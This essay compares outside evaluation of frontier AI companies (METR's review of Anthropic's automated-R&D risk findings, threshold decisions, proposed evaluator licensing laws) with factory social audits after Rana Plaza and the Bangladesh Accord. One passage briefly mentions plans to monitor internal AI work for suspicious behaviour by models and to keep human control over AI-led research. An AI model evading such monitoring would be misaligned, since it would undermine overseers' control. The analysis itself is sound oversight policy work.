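METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what can happen to a critical finding when the evaluator agrees with the company's conclusion. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model that can do research could advance dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, faster than people can make them safe.

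Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that this answer could mean anything from 0% to 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero.

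Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five, however, had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Asking only the people who gave alarming answers to reconsider can bias a survey even without pressure.

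The survey also opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level. METR doubts that people can judge such things well in any case. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI ran all the experiments and people chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.

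Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It called its main objections "significant" and reserved "critical" for problems that would make it disagree with the conclusion. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Agreeing on other grounds is an honest way to review a weak argument for a correct conclusion, but it let Anthropic keep its conclusion without first producing better evidence.

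On April 27, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The first covered the Risk Report as it stood. The second dropped two objections because METR expected Anthropic to revise the text, mainly to clarify that one employee had not answered directly. METR published both and recommended the first version to readers, which kept the mistake on record.

The expected revision would correct the description of the survey but would not fix the survey's weaknesses. For next time, METR also recommended more participants, neutral wording, an answer option for chances below 1%, and earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on research. By the end of April, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A factory audit would have a similar problem if the factory moved to a new building before the report on the old one arrived.

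### The threshold Anthropic met in November

METR's objection about partial automation became important within months. Anthropic's policy now has an early warning threshold, which is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report.

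In its November review, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read METR's separate assessment of research speed at Anthropic and thought the company did seem to have crossed the threshold.

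Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its changing position is easiest to follow in its filings for investors:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| August | AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It might "imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
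| November 9 | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on expected progress as well as on what a current model can do. Acting on expected progress makes sense for a warning, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. But Zinner points out that METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the main basis for the decision.

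The order of events doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Three days before METR published its review, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold, though METR had been working inside the company since August. The need to inform investors may have mattered as much. A company can be sued over a misleading prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

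Meeting the threshold has had few definite consequences so far. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans more security research and more systematic alignment tests. These measures could be valuable, but Anthropic sets the plans and judges its own progress, subject to outside review of its risk reports. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

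An earlier version of the policy specified the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic then dropped several commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports Anthropic's argument that following such a rule blindly while competitors continued would not make the world safer. That may be true, but an evaluator who finds that Anthropic has crossed a threshold can no longer cite a commitment to stop.

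杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic may update its policy again to preserve human control, and has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any frontier company to change or sidestep a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In November, Anthropic instead declared the threshold met before it considered any current model to have met it, which was more cautious than its policy's critics might have predicted.

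### Release dates and delivery dates

A factory that finds a fault the day before shipping has to choose between delivering bad shirts and delivering late, perhaps paying for air freight. An AI company that finds a problem shortly before a release has a similar choice. It sets its own release date, so it can postpone without asking a customer, but a rival may release first.

The timing of a finding therefore affects what the company can do about it. OpenAI had time to update GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's preliminary findings, but the final report arrived only four days before release. Four days might be enough to adjust a filter, but hardly enough to retrain the model and test it again. A company that wants evaluators to influence its decisions should give them access before it sets the release date, or set the date only after they report.

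AI companies can fix some faults after release, which a factory can't do with a shirt it has sold. This tempts them to release a model first and repair it later. A company can fix a weak filter on a model that runs on its own computers, but if people have already downloaded the model's weights, it can't fix their copies.

Delaying a release would also do little to reduce the danger METR was reviewing, because AI speeds up research while the company uses it internally. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report covered a model that was intended only for internal use and was somewhat more capable than the company's best public one. To reduce the danger, Anthropic would have to limit what its staff and agents do with such models, or slow the training of the next one.

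### What a binding response would require

The mildest obligation would be a duty to reply in public. The company might have 30 days to accept or reject each serious finding, give reasons, and say what it will change and by when. The evaluator would then check the change and publish the result. After METR's February review, for example, Anthropic would have had to say whether it would repeat the survey with better questions. Researchers could also count companies' responses instead of guessing which problems they had fixed without saying so. A company could still refuse to make a change, but readers would know that it had refused.

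A rule to delay a release would have more effect on models meant for customers. The company would have to agree beforehand which findings trigger a delay and who can end it. The rule isn't binding if the chief executive can waive it just before a launch. A board committee or an outside body could make the decision instead, but this would help only if that body used its powers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

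If a company changed its mind about fixing a problem, only a regulator's order could force it to, and proposed laws differ on who would have that power. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Without verification, a company could close a case by announcing a safeguard that doesn't work.

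Heavier consequences would also give companies more reason to hide problems and pressure evaluators. A factory that could lose all its orders over one finding will pay more for false records, and an AI company facing a six-month delay would care much more about who evaluates it. So if an evaluation can lead to a binding order, the company must not be able to choose or dismiss the evaluator.

They also need a rule for uncertain findings. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic, for example, was just short of the threshold of 2. If every obligation began at exactly 2, the company and the regulator could argue for months about whether the true figure was above it, while the models kept improving. Obligations could instead start at a lower figure and increase with the estimate. At an estimated factor of 1.5, the company might have to give a second evaluator access, and at 2 it might have to show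 that it could still supervise its AI researchers before training a more capable model.

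## Who is responsible when an audit is wrong

A manager who ignores an auditor's warning about a locked exit is at fault if people die in a fire. If the auditor never gave the warning, survivors may want compensation from the auditor too, but they have rarely received it. None of the firms that audited factories in Rana Plaza donated to the fund for its victims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

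An auditing firm has a contract with the brand or factory that ordered the audit. That client could complain about a careless report, but it has little reason to if the mistake made its factory or supplier look good. Injured workers have no contract with the auditor and probably never saw its report. To sue, they must show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect them from harm. Even then, the auditor can argue that the hazard was outside its assignment.

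### TÜV Rheinland

The survivors and campaign groups who complained about TÜV Rheinland's audit at Rana Plaza used the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises instead of going to court. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies. Each participating government has a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints and offers mediation but can't fine a company or award damages.

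According to OECD Watch, the complainants wanted TÜV Rheinland to pay for victims' psychological treatment and to help strengthen Bangladesh's law on auditors' liability. The German contact point suggested a smaller settlement. Under it, the two sides would agree on what social audits are good for and hold further talks with others in the industry, and TÜV would make a "humanitarian gesture" without admitting guilt.

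According to the OECD, the two sides still disagreed too deeply about social audits to settle after two years of mediation. They also disagree about how the talks ended. A lawyer from ECCHR and the head of the women's rights group FEMNET, both complainants, wrote for the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that TÜV Rheinland broke off negotiations while the final text was being drafted. They also complained that they could not use their main means of pressure, campaigning, during the mediation. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) mentions only that intensive negotiations failed, and adds that complainants from Bangladesh had stayed out because they would not accept confidentiality.

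TÜV Rheinland announced that the German Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Final Statement of the German National Contact Point* (2018) had exonerated it. In the passages TÜV quotes, the contact point found no sign that anything TÜV's Indian affiliate had written contributed to the disaster, and no evidence that auditors without training in structural analysis could have recognised the danger. These passages support TÜV on the collapse, but they don't deal with the complaint's other charges, such as child labour. The contact point also recommended discussing whether buyers rather than factory owners should pay for audits, and whether audits should cover building safety.

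The reasoning about expertise is fair to the individual auditors, but as a general rule it would let a firm avoid responsibility by sending people who don't know what to look for.

### RINA

RINA could not argue that safety was outside the scope of its audit, because the SA8000 certificate it issued to Ali Enterprises covered safety. On the sixth anniversary of the fire, an association of victims and their families, together with unions and campaign groups, complained to Italy's contact point. They argued that RINA should have identified child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems, and should have demanded repairs before certifying the factory. According to the OECD, RINA replied that it had followed the accreditation rules and standards.

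An outside conciliator held two meetings in 2019, and the parties drafted a settlement. The complainants accepted it, but RINA refused to sign. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says the settlement would have led to payments to the families and required RINA to improve its audits.

In December 2020, the Italian National Contact Point recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture without admitting liability, express sympathy, and improve its checks in risky countries. The contact point could not publish the conciliator's report because RINA objected (*Italy*, 2020). RINA wrote that it felt deep sympathy but would not apologise, because it rejected any liability. According to OECD Watch, by August 2022 RINA had given money to a school in Lahore but nothing to the families of the people who died in Karachi.

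The Italian recommendations did not settle whether the inspection had been negligent. A court could have ordered RINA to produce its working papers and put its inspectors under oath.

### Das v. George Weston

Four Bangladeshi citizens sued the auditing firm Bureau Veritas, the Canadian retailer Loblaw and Loblaw's parent, George Weston, over the Rana Plaza collapse. Their proposed class action in Ontario claimed C$2 billion. Loblaw's Joe Fresh brand had bought clothes from a factory in the building, and Loblaw had hired Bureau Veritas to audit the factory in 2011 and 2012. Both times, Loblaw chose a "basic social audit" that excluded the building's structure, according to BHR Law's *Das v George Weston*. Loblaw's chairman later acknowledged that workers had been "exposed to unacceptable risk".

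Justice Paul Perell dismissed the case in July 2017, before any trial. In Ontario, the law of the place where a wrong occurs governs the claim. The plaintiffs argued that the important decisions had been made in Ontario, but the courts held that the wrong occurred in Bangladesh, where people were hurt. Bangladeshi law allowed only one year to sue, so most of the claims were too late, except those of class members born on or after April 22, 1996, who were children when the building fell.

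In the Rana Plaza class action, the court had to decide whether Bureau Veritas owed the workers a duty of care. The plaintiffs compared the firm to a government building inspector, whom the public can expect to notice a dangerous building. The judge, Perell, rejected the comparison because Bureau Veritas was a private firm with a limited assignment. He also held that a firm is liable for failing to act only if the victims reasonably relied on it to act, and that nobody could reasonably have relied on this audit to check the structure. Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff (2017), members of the law firm that defended Bureau Veritas, describe this reasoning in *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action*.

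The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2018. It accepted that an auditor could owe a duty to people other than its client, but only within the work the auditor had undertaken, according to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*. This leaves some room for a claim by workers whose auditor had agreed to check the exits and missed a locked one. But this was an Ontario court interpreting Bangladeshi law. Pitel (2018), in *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim*, finds this part of the decision perhaps the most disquieting, because there was hardly any Bangladeshi authority on the point and the experts relied mostly on Indian and English cases.

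The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in 2019. By then, Perell had awarded the defendants about C$2.3 million in legal costs, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Arati Rani Das, et al. v. George Weston Limited, et al* (2019). The Court of Appeal cut the award by 30% because the case served the public interest, leaving roughly C$1.6 million. A public fund had supported the lawsuit and may have had to pay some of this, but the sum would still discourage the next group of workers from suing.

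The judgment also makes a narrow audit legally safer than a broad one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Loblaw might have been close enough to the workers to owe them a duty if its own policy had mentioned structural safety. A brand's lawyer could reasonably conclude that the policy should leave structural safety out.

### Giving workers a claim under the contract

The simplest proposed remedy is to give workers rights under the audit contract. In a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre article, the two complainants suggest a clause that would let workers claim damages from the auditor if they are harmed by a relevant danger that the audit failed to identify. Sending an incompetent auditor or keeping incomplete records would breach the contract. If the auditor missed a major violation, it would have to prove that it had followed professional standards, rather than workers having to prove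 that it hadn't.

Such a clause would have helped the families in Karachi a good deal, because RINA would have had to explain how a competent inspector could pass the factory there. It might have done less for the victims of Rana Plaza, because TÜV would have argued that the building's structure was not a "relevant" danger in an audit of labour conditions, so the contract would also need to set a minimum scope for the audit.

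Brands can hold auditors liable without waiting for workers to sue. KiK, which paid compensation to the families of the Ali Enterprises victims, has since moved to make auditing companies legally responsible for what they report. Most brands have little reason to do the same unless they expect to be sued.

Auditors could bear liability without leaving the trade, despite the usual objection that it would drive them away. If one audited factory in 20,000 has a disaster that a careful audit would have prevented, and the auditor then owes $20 million, the expected cost is $1,000 per audit. That would more than double the price of the cheapest audits but would not end the trade, and a buyer who can't afford it is buying an audit too cheap to rely on. A single claim could still bankrupt a small firm, so auditors would need insurance, and probably a cap on damages. Courts also worry that liability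 will drive businesses away. Mondaq's *Who is my neighbour* notes that the Ontario court was mindful of not deterring responsible foreign investment.

Liability could also make auditors say less in their reports. Sometimes that would be an improvement, since an auditor who feared a lawsuit would not have called the construction at Rana Plaza good without examining it. But auditors might also stop mentioning anything outside their checklist. An auditor who notices a crack in the building while counting time cards may worry that writing it down creates a duty to investigate it. A contract could protect honest warnings about hazards outside the assignment while leaving the auditor liable for those inside it.

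### Who checks the auditors

Without lawsuits, the main check on an auditing firm is accreditation, in which another body decides whether the firm is fit to audit. Under SA8000, Social Accountability International writes the standard, a related body called SAAS accredits certification firms, and those firms inspect factories. The standard's owner recognises only certificates from firms qualified under SAAS rules, according to a certificate that SGS (2025) issued to an Italian clothing company.

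SAAS can stop a firm from doing SA8000 audits. RINA has been accredited since 2001 and stayed on the list of accredited firms after the Ali Enterprises fire. Its entry, which Social Accountability International updated in August 2023, shows accreditation until October 31, 2026. The entry lists 15 countries where RINA may carry out SA8000 audits, and Pakistan is not among them. If SAAS removed Pakistan because of the fire, that was a real sanction, but the entry gives no reason.

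Accreditors mainly check whether an audit firm has suitable procedures and follows them. They see far fewer factories than the firm does, and a correctly completed form looks the same whether or not the exits were open. As RINA's defence shows, a firm that followed the accreditor's rules can also cite them when its audit turns out to be wrong. An accreditor would learn much more by re-inspecting a random sample of factories.

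BSCI has fewer layers. ECCHR says inspection firms generally need approval from the organisation whose standard they apply. After Rana Plaza, ECCHR asked BSCI to drop auditors that broke its rules and to let workers bring claims against them. BSCI's representatives conceded only that auditing firms' liability and the sanctions against them needed clarifying.

### What AI laws require now

People harmed by an AI model that had passed an evaluation would face similar obstacles. The evaluator's agreement is with the company, and a court that followed *Das* would limit the evaluator's duty to the hazards it had agreed to test for. Reliance might be easier to prove, because AI evaluators publish their findings and a business customer could show it had read them. Carelessness would be harder to prove, because courts usually ask whether a professional fell below the standards of the profession,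 and AI evaluation has few. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to construct tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Large claims could also destroy the field. A court judgment over one serious cyberattack could exceed all the money METR has raised. Making evaluators liable only for gross negligence or for knowingly misleading readers would be more realistic, at least until the profession has agreed on standards and insurers understand the risk.

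The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, companies with the most capable models should test their models and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. The company chooses the evaluators. It may go without them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched early and found nobody suitable. If it finds nobody, it should allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code also calls for companies to give outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against them for publishing.

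California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and report how much outside evaluators helped assess a model, but they don't have to use any. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments recur across American and foreign rules. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Illinois's SB 315 differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring independent audits. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the Illinois law as enacted by August.

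On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state approves to assess AI. He also signed AB 1405, which requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out an audit that a company needs in order to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

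A register of auditors gives the state some of the power SAAS has over SA8000 auditors, but only if the state agency removes bad auditors from it. If firms only have to fill in a form to register, the public will learn little more from the register than which firms exist.

### Licences in exchange for legal protection

Pillsbury explains that the 2025 version of SB 813 would have given a company whose AI passed an audit a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the company had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. That version failed. Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea of IVOs, then planned to return with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Xinhua's account of the signed law mentions no protection for companies.

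Other states have considered similar bargains. An Ohio bill would presume that a company is not liable for harm from a model that had passed an audit, though an injured person could still win by rebutting that presumption. The state's attorney general could revoke an evaluator's licence and reject significant changes to its methods, according to the Ohio Legislature. Minnesota also has a bill for licensed evaluators. An explainer given to the Minnesota House of Representatives describes a voluntary "gold standard" seal, to which a state could add stronger incentives. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

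Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would require large developers to be audited every six months by evaluators licensed by a state. The draft shields the evaluators from liability, but not the developers. ML Strategies says it would also override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, evaluators would have to test the models as well as check the company's paperwork, and attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment.

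*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the July bill that OpenAI later backed, also provides for licensed evaluators. The bill does not define giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a company could give evaluators early access without triggering the duties that come with a release.

| Law or proposal | Who approves the evaluator | Who can remove it | Who is liable for harm | What a pass earns the company |
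|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company, using the code's criteria | The company | The code adds no rule | Evidence that it complies with the AI Act |
| California's SB 813, 2025 version | The state | The state, at the latest when a three-year term ends | The company, unless its defence succeeds | A defence against injury and property claims |
| Ohio's bill | The state | The attorney general | The company, if the victim rebuts the presumption | A presumption that it is not liable |
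| Federal draft of June 2026 | A state | Presumably the same state | The company, but not the evaluator | Compliance with the duty to be audited |

AI companies have their own proposals. Fathom, which promotes licensed evaluators, reports that OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role. An earlier framework from Anthropic would have let the government block or deter the release of a model that outsiders found unacceptably risky. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, is weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk to stop a model. A careless evaluator would have no licence to lose, so the main sanction would be damage to its reputation, and the company could still hire it.

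Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI. If a single body tested every company's models, companies could not choose their evaluator. But that body's mistakes would affect everyone, so it would matter a great deal who appointed its leaders and whether the industry paid for it.

### Would protection create demand for easy passes?

Supporters of the bargain argue that companies won't volunteer for demanding evaluations without something in return. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Both can be right, depending on how hard the evaluations are to pass.

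Suppose a company expects to pay $100 million in claims for harm from its model. Safety work costing $30 million would halve the harm. Passing an audit would halve what the company pays for whatever harm remains.

| Rule | Company's cost without the safety work | Company's cost with the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A pass gives no protection | $100 million | $80 million |
| Evaluators pass the model only after the work | $100 million | $55 million |
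| An evaluator passes the model either way | $50 million | $55 million |

Without legal protection, the company saves $20 million by doing the work. Protection raises the saving to $45 million if every evaluator insists on the work, which is the outcome supporters hope for. But if even one approved evaluator is lenient, the company does better by skipping the work, and the victims bear half of the loss. Without protection, the loss would have been smaller and the victims would have been fully compensated.

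Nobody appears to have tested this on AI companies, but evidence from other audits points towards the third row. Plants in Gujarat got false passes from auditors they could choose. Clothing suppliers ask auditing firms whether they are strict or flexible, although a pass brings the suppliers orders, not immunity from lawsuits. Employers in New York seem to have weighed the risk of lawsuits when deciding whether to post an audit of their hiring software, so companies probably notice how an audit affects their liability.

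Licensing helps only if the state finds the lenient evaluators. Ohio's attorney general could revoke a licence, but would first need to know that a pass was undeserved, and a serious failure may come years later or not at all. If a licence from any state is enough under the federal draft, evaluators can apply wherever the requirements are lowest. The draft also shields evaluators from liability, so a victim could not sue the one that made the mistake.

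A state that wants to offer legal protection should therefore assign the evaluator, or at least pay for random back-checks of its work. It should limit the protection to hazards the evaluator examined, so that a good result on biological weapons gives no defence after a cyberattack. Anyone who sues should be able to see the full report, under a court's confidentiality order if necessary, because a presumption is close to immunity if the evidence needed to rebut it is secret.

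## The Bangladesh Accord and other designs that did better

Courts and mediators obtained very little from the firms that had audited Rana Plaza, but unions had more success with the brands. Three weeks after the collapse, unions and brands signed a five-year contract, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). It required brands to get dangerous factories repaired, and those that didn't could face binding arbitration. Campaign groups had signed a memorandum on fire and building safety in March 2012, eight months before the Tazreen factory burned.

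The first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015, 220 brands had joined.

### How the contract worked

A steering committee ran the programme. Unions and brands had up to three seats each, the International Labour Organization (ILO) supplied a neutral chair, and factory owners had no seats. The committee hired a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory at the same time. Unless the inspector was clearly incompetent or dishonest, the committee could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports. Brands covered the costs in proportion to how much clothing they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Factory owners therefore neither chose nor paid the engineers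 who inspected their buildings.

At a large supplier, the process went like this:

1. Each brand handed over a list of its suppliers. The factories that made roughly 65% of its Bangladeshi clothing had to accept full inspections and repairs. The rest got a more limited first inspection, and any that proved high-risk joined the full programme.
2. Engineers working for the chief inspector checked the building, its wiring and its fire safety.
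3. Within two weeks, the inspector sent a report to the managers, the workers' representatives and the brands. Within six weeks of sharing it at most, the inspector published it with the repair plan.
4. The brands required the factory to finish each repair by a fixed date. If it had to close for the work, it had to keep paying its workers for up to six months.
5. The brands agreed to make the repairs affordable, through the terms of their orders, loans or direct payment. They also promised to keep ordering at least as much as before for two years, provided that the business was commercially viable.
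6. If a factory refused to take part, its brands sent a notice and then a warning. If it still refused, they had to stop buying from it.

An engineer had judged Rana Plaza unsafe the day before it fell, but managers could still order people back inside. Under the Accord, an inspector who found a severe and imminent danger had to tell the workers' representatives and the unions immediately. Brands had to make their suppliers respect workers' right to stay out of a building they reasonably believed was unsafe, without losing pay. Workers could also complain to the inspector in confidence.

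A union that thought a brand was neglecting its duties could take the dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could appeal to an arbitrator, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrator's award. This was much easier than the Rana Plaza victims' lawsuit in Ontario, because a union only had to show that a brand had broken its contract, and could do so before anyone was hurt.

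According to a UNI official cited by Rappler (2021), two retailers had to pay large sums after such disputes. The settlements keep the retailers' names secret, so other brands could see that the contract could be enforced, but not exactly what the two had done wrong.

### What the inspectors found

The first inspections found 93,576 hazards in 1,755 factories, or about 53 each, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. Follow-up visits had found another 58,367 by December 2025. Since Western brands had been auditing their suppliers for years, many of these factories had presumably passed social audits.

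In April 2026, IndustriALL reported that factories had repaired 81% of hazards, down from 92% in an earlier count. The share may have fallen because inspectors kept finding new hazards. If the 92% referred only to the first 93,576 hazards, the number repaired would have risen from about 86,000 to about 123,000, which is 81% of all 152,000. But the union's total for inspections fell from 66,000 to 48,000, which a running total can't do, so its figures are only a rough guide.

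By 2026, 665 of about 1,800 factories had fixed everything on their original list. This count understates progress, because a factory that has fixed 52 of its 53 hazards still counts as unfinished. More than 1,200 had completed over 90% of their repairs by June 2020, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brands, manufacturers & unions launch RMG Sustainability Council to sustain workplace safety* (2020). But the last few repairs can be vital. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo written with two other labour rights groups, points out that some factories past the 90% mark still lack an adequate fire alarm or sprinklers.

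According to the memo, the Accord saved thousands of workers from injury or death. Nobody can check that number, because disasters like Rana Plaza are too rare to count how many the repairs prevented. The repairs themselves are better evidence than a good audit score, because a factory can coach its workers for a day but can't put up a fire staircase just for an inspector's visit.

The evidence that the binding contract made the difference is weaker. Walmart, Target, Macy's and other North American retailers did not want to risk court cases at home, so they formed a separate programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose members held one another to account without courts. The Alliance covered about 600 factories and closed in 2018 with 90% of the planned repairs done. Like the Accord, it cut off factories that would not cooperate. Perhaps factories in both programmes made repairs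 mainly because they risked losing many large customers at once. But the Alliance's members might have promised much less if their European rivals had not already signed the Accord.

### Who paid for the repairs

*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to estimate how garment workers fared after Rana Plaza. It compares them with workers in a mix of other industries where pay and conditions had followed similar trends before the collapse.

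An index of working conditions, which includes benefits as well as health and safety, improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Bossavie and colleagues also cite focus groups from 2017, in which one worker said he could now speak up if he saw a crack in a wall.

The results for pay were worse. Relative to the comparison group, women's wages were about 20% higher in late 2013, no different in 2015, and 20% to 25% lower in 2016. Men's wages showed no lasting change, but men worked 3.7 more hours a week. By 2016, women were also 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract, although this result is less certain because the two groups' contract rates were already following different trends before the collapse. The main owners' association had fewer factories on its register after 2013, but total employment in the industry did not noticeably fall.

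The study measures the combined effect of the Accord, the Alliance, a higher minimum wage, and buyers' new reluctance to use factories that subcontract, so it can't isolate how much of this the Accord caused. Still, the cost of repairs may help explain the wage losses. According to Bossavie and colleagues, factories financed most of the work themselves while buyers kept pressing for lower prices, and some factories raised their workers' production targets to recover the cost.

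One weakness in the contract is that the brands promised only to make safety improvements "financially feasible". An arbitrator can easily tell whether a factory missed its deadline for a fire door, but it is much harder to decide whether a price of $3.10 a shirt made the door financially feasible.

### The boiler at Multifabs

On July 3, 2017, a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a Bangladeshi factory that produced for well-known Western brands. The explosion blew out the walls of the room, killed 13 people and injured more than 50, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*. The Accord's independent engineers had inspected the factory repeatedly and thoroughly, but their programme did not cover boilers.

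Brands relied on ordinary social audits for boiler safety. TÜV Rheinland audited Multifabs in May 2016 under the BSCI scheme and gave it a B, which meant no follow-up was necessary. The auditor listed nine safety problems, among them poor protection against noise. The Accord's engineers had listed 131 in April 2014, including inadequate sprinklers and too few escape routes.

Clean Clothes Campaign emphasizes the contrast between 9 and 131, which is a little unfair because the factory had two years in between to make repairs. But in August 2016, three months after TÜV's visit, more than 40 of the 131 problems still needed fixing. The Accord had published its findings, so the auditor could have looked them up, but TÜV's report never mentioned them. The auditor also gave the factory an A for freedom of association, although it had no union.

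Clean Clothes Campaign does not say whether TÜV examined the boiler, so a better audit might not have prevented the explosion. The 40 outstanding hazards are stronger evidence against the audit. They provide an unplanned check of the auditor's work, which social audits hardly ever get, and the auditor did badly on it. However, this is only one factory, and a campaign group chose it.

After the explosion, the Accord tried out boiler inspections at some factories. In June 2019, shortly before it lost control of its programme in Bangladesh, it decided to extend them to the rest.

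### Factory owners get a vote

Some of the factory owners' complaints about the Accord were reasonable. Foreign brands and a committee in which owners had no vote could shut a Bangladeshi company out of a large part of its market, while the company paid for most of the repairs. When the unions later pressed for a new agreement, the owners' association replied that the government and a new national body were more than capable of keeping standards high, according to Just Style. The groups behind the 2025 memo agree that public inspection should eventually take over. But the authorities had failed to keep people out of Rana Plaza, so it mattered a great deal how soon they took over and who was in charge until then.

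Owners also complain about delays and changing demands. Mohammad Hatem, who heads the knitwear manufacturers' association, told The Financial Express that factories wait months for a follow-up inspection and that inspectors add new findings even after five audits. His own factory has made 96% of its original repairs but still has no completion letter. He calls the remaining demands illogical. One is to install a sprinkler system because the building is 77 feet high, and buildings over 75 feet must have one. He also says he spent $96,000 on a pump and the inspectors then asked for a different kind.

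In 2018, factory owners who had lost customers under the Accord went to court, and the government threatened to close the programme. The following year, the Accord agreed to hand its Bangladeshi staff and inspections to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), which took over in June 2020. Owners, brands and unions each have six seats on the RSC's board, so the unions' share of the votes fell from a half to a third. Owners and brands split the running costs.

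The inspectors and the safety standards were largely the same as before, so this is a rare chance to see what happens when the audited parties join the board. Clean Clothes Campaign and its partners took these figures from the RSC's records:

| Year | Factories that received a formal warning | Factories barred from supplying Accord brands |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | 24 |
| 2022 | 99 | 17 |
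| 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| 2024, to October | 18 | 5 |

The RSC's own minutes suggest that the numbers fell because the rules had loosened rather than because the remaining factories had become safer. In March 2023, the board heard that it was now "much easier" for factories to get off the warning list. New rules gave extra time to factories that had shown "willingness" or had finished 90% of their repairs, which almost all had.

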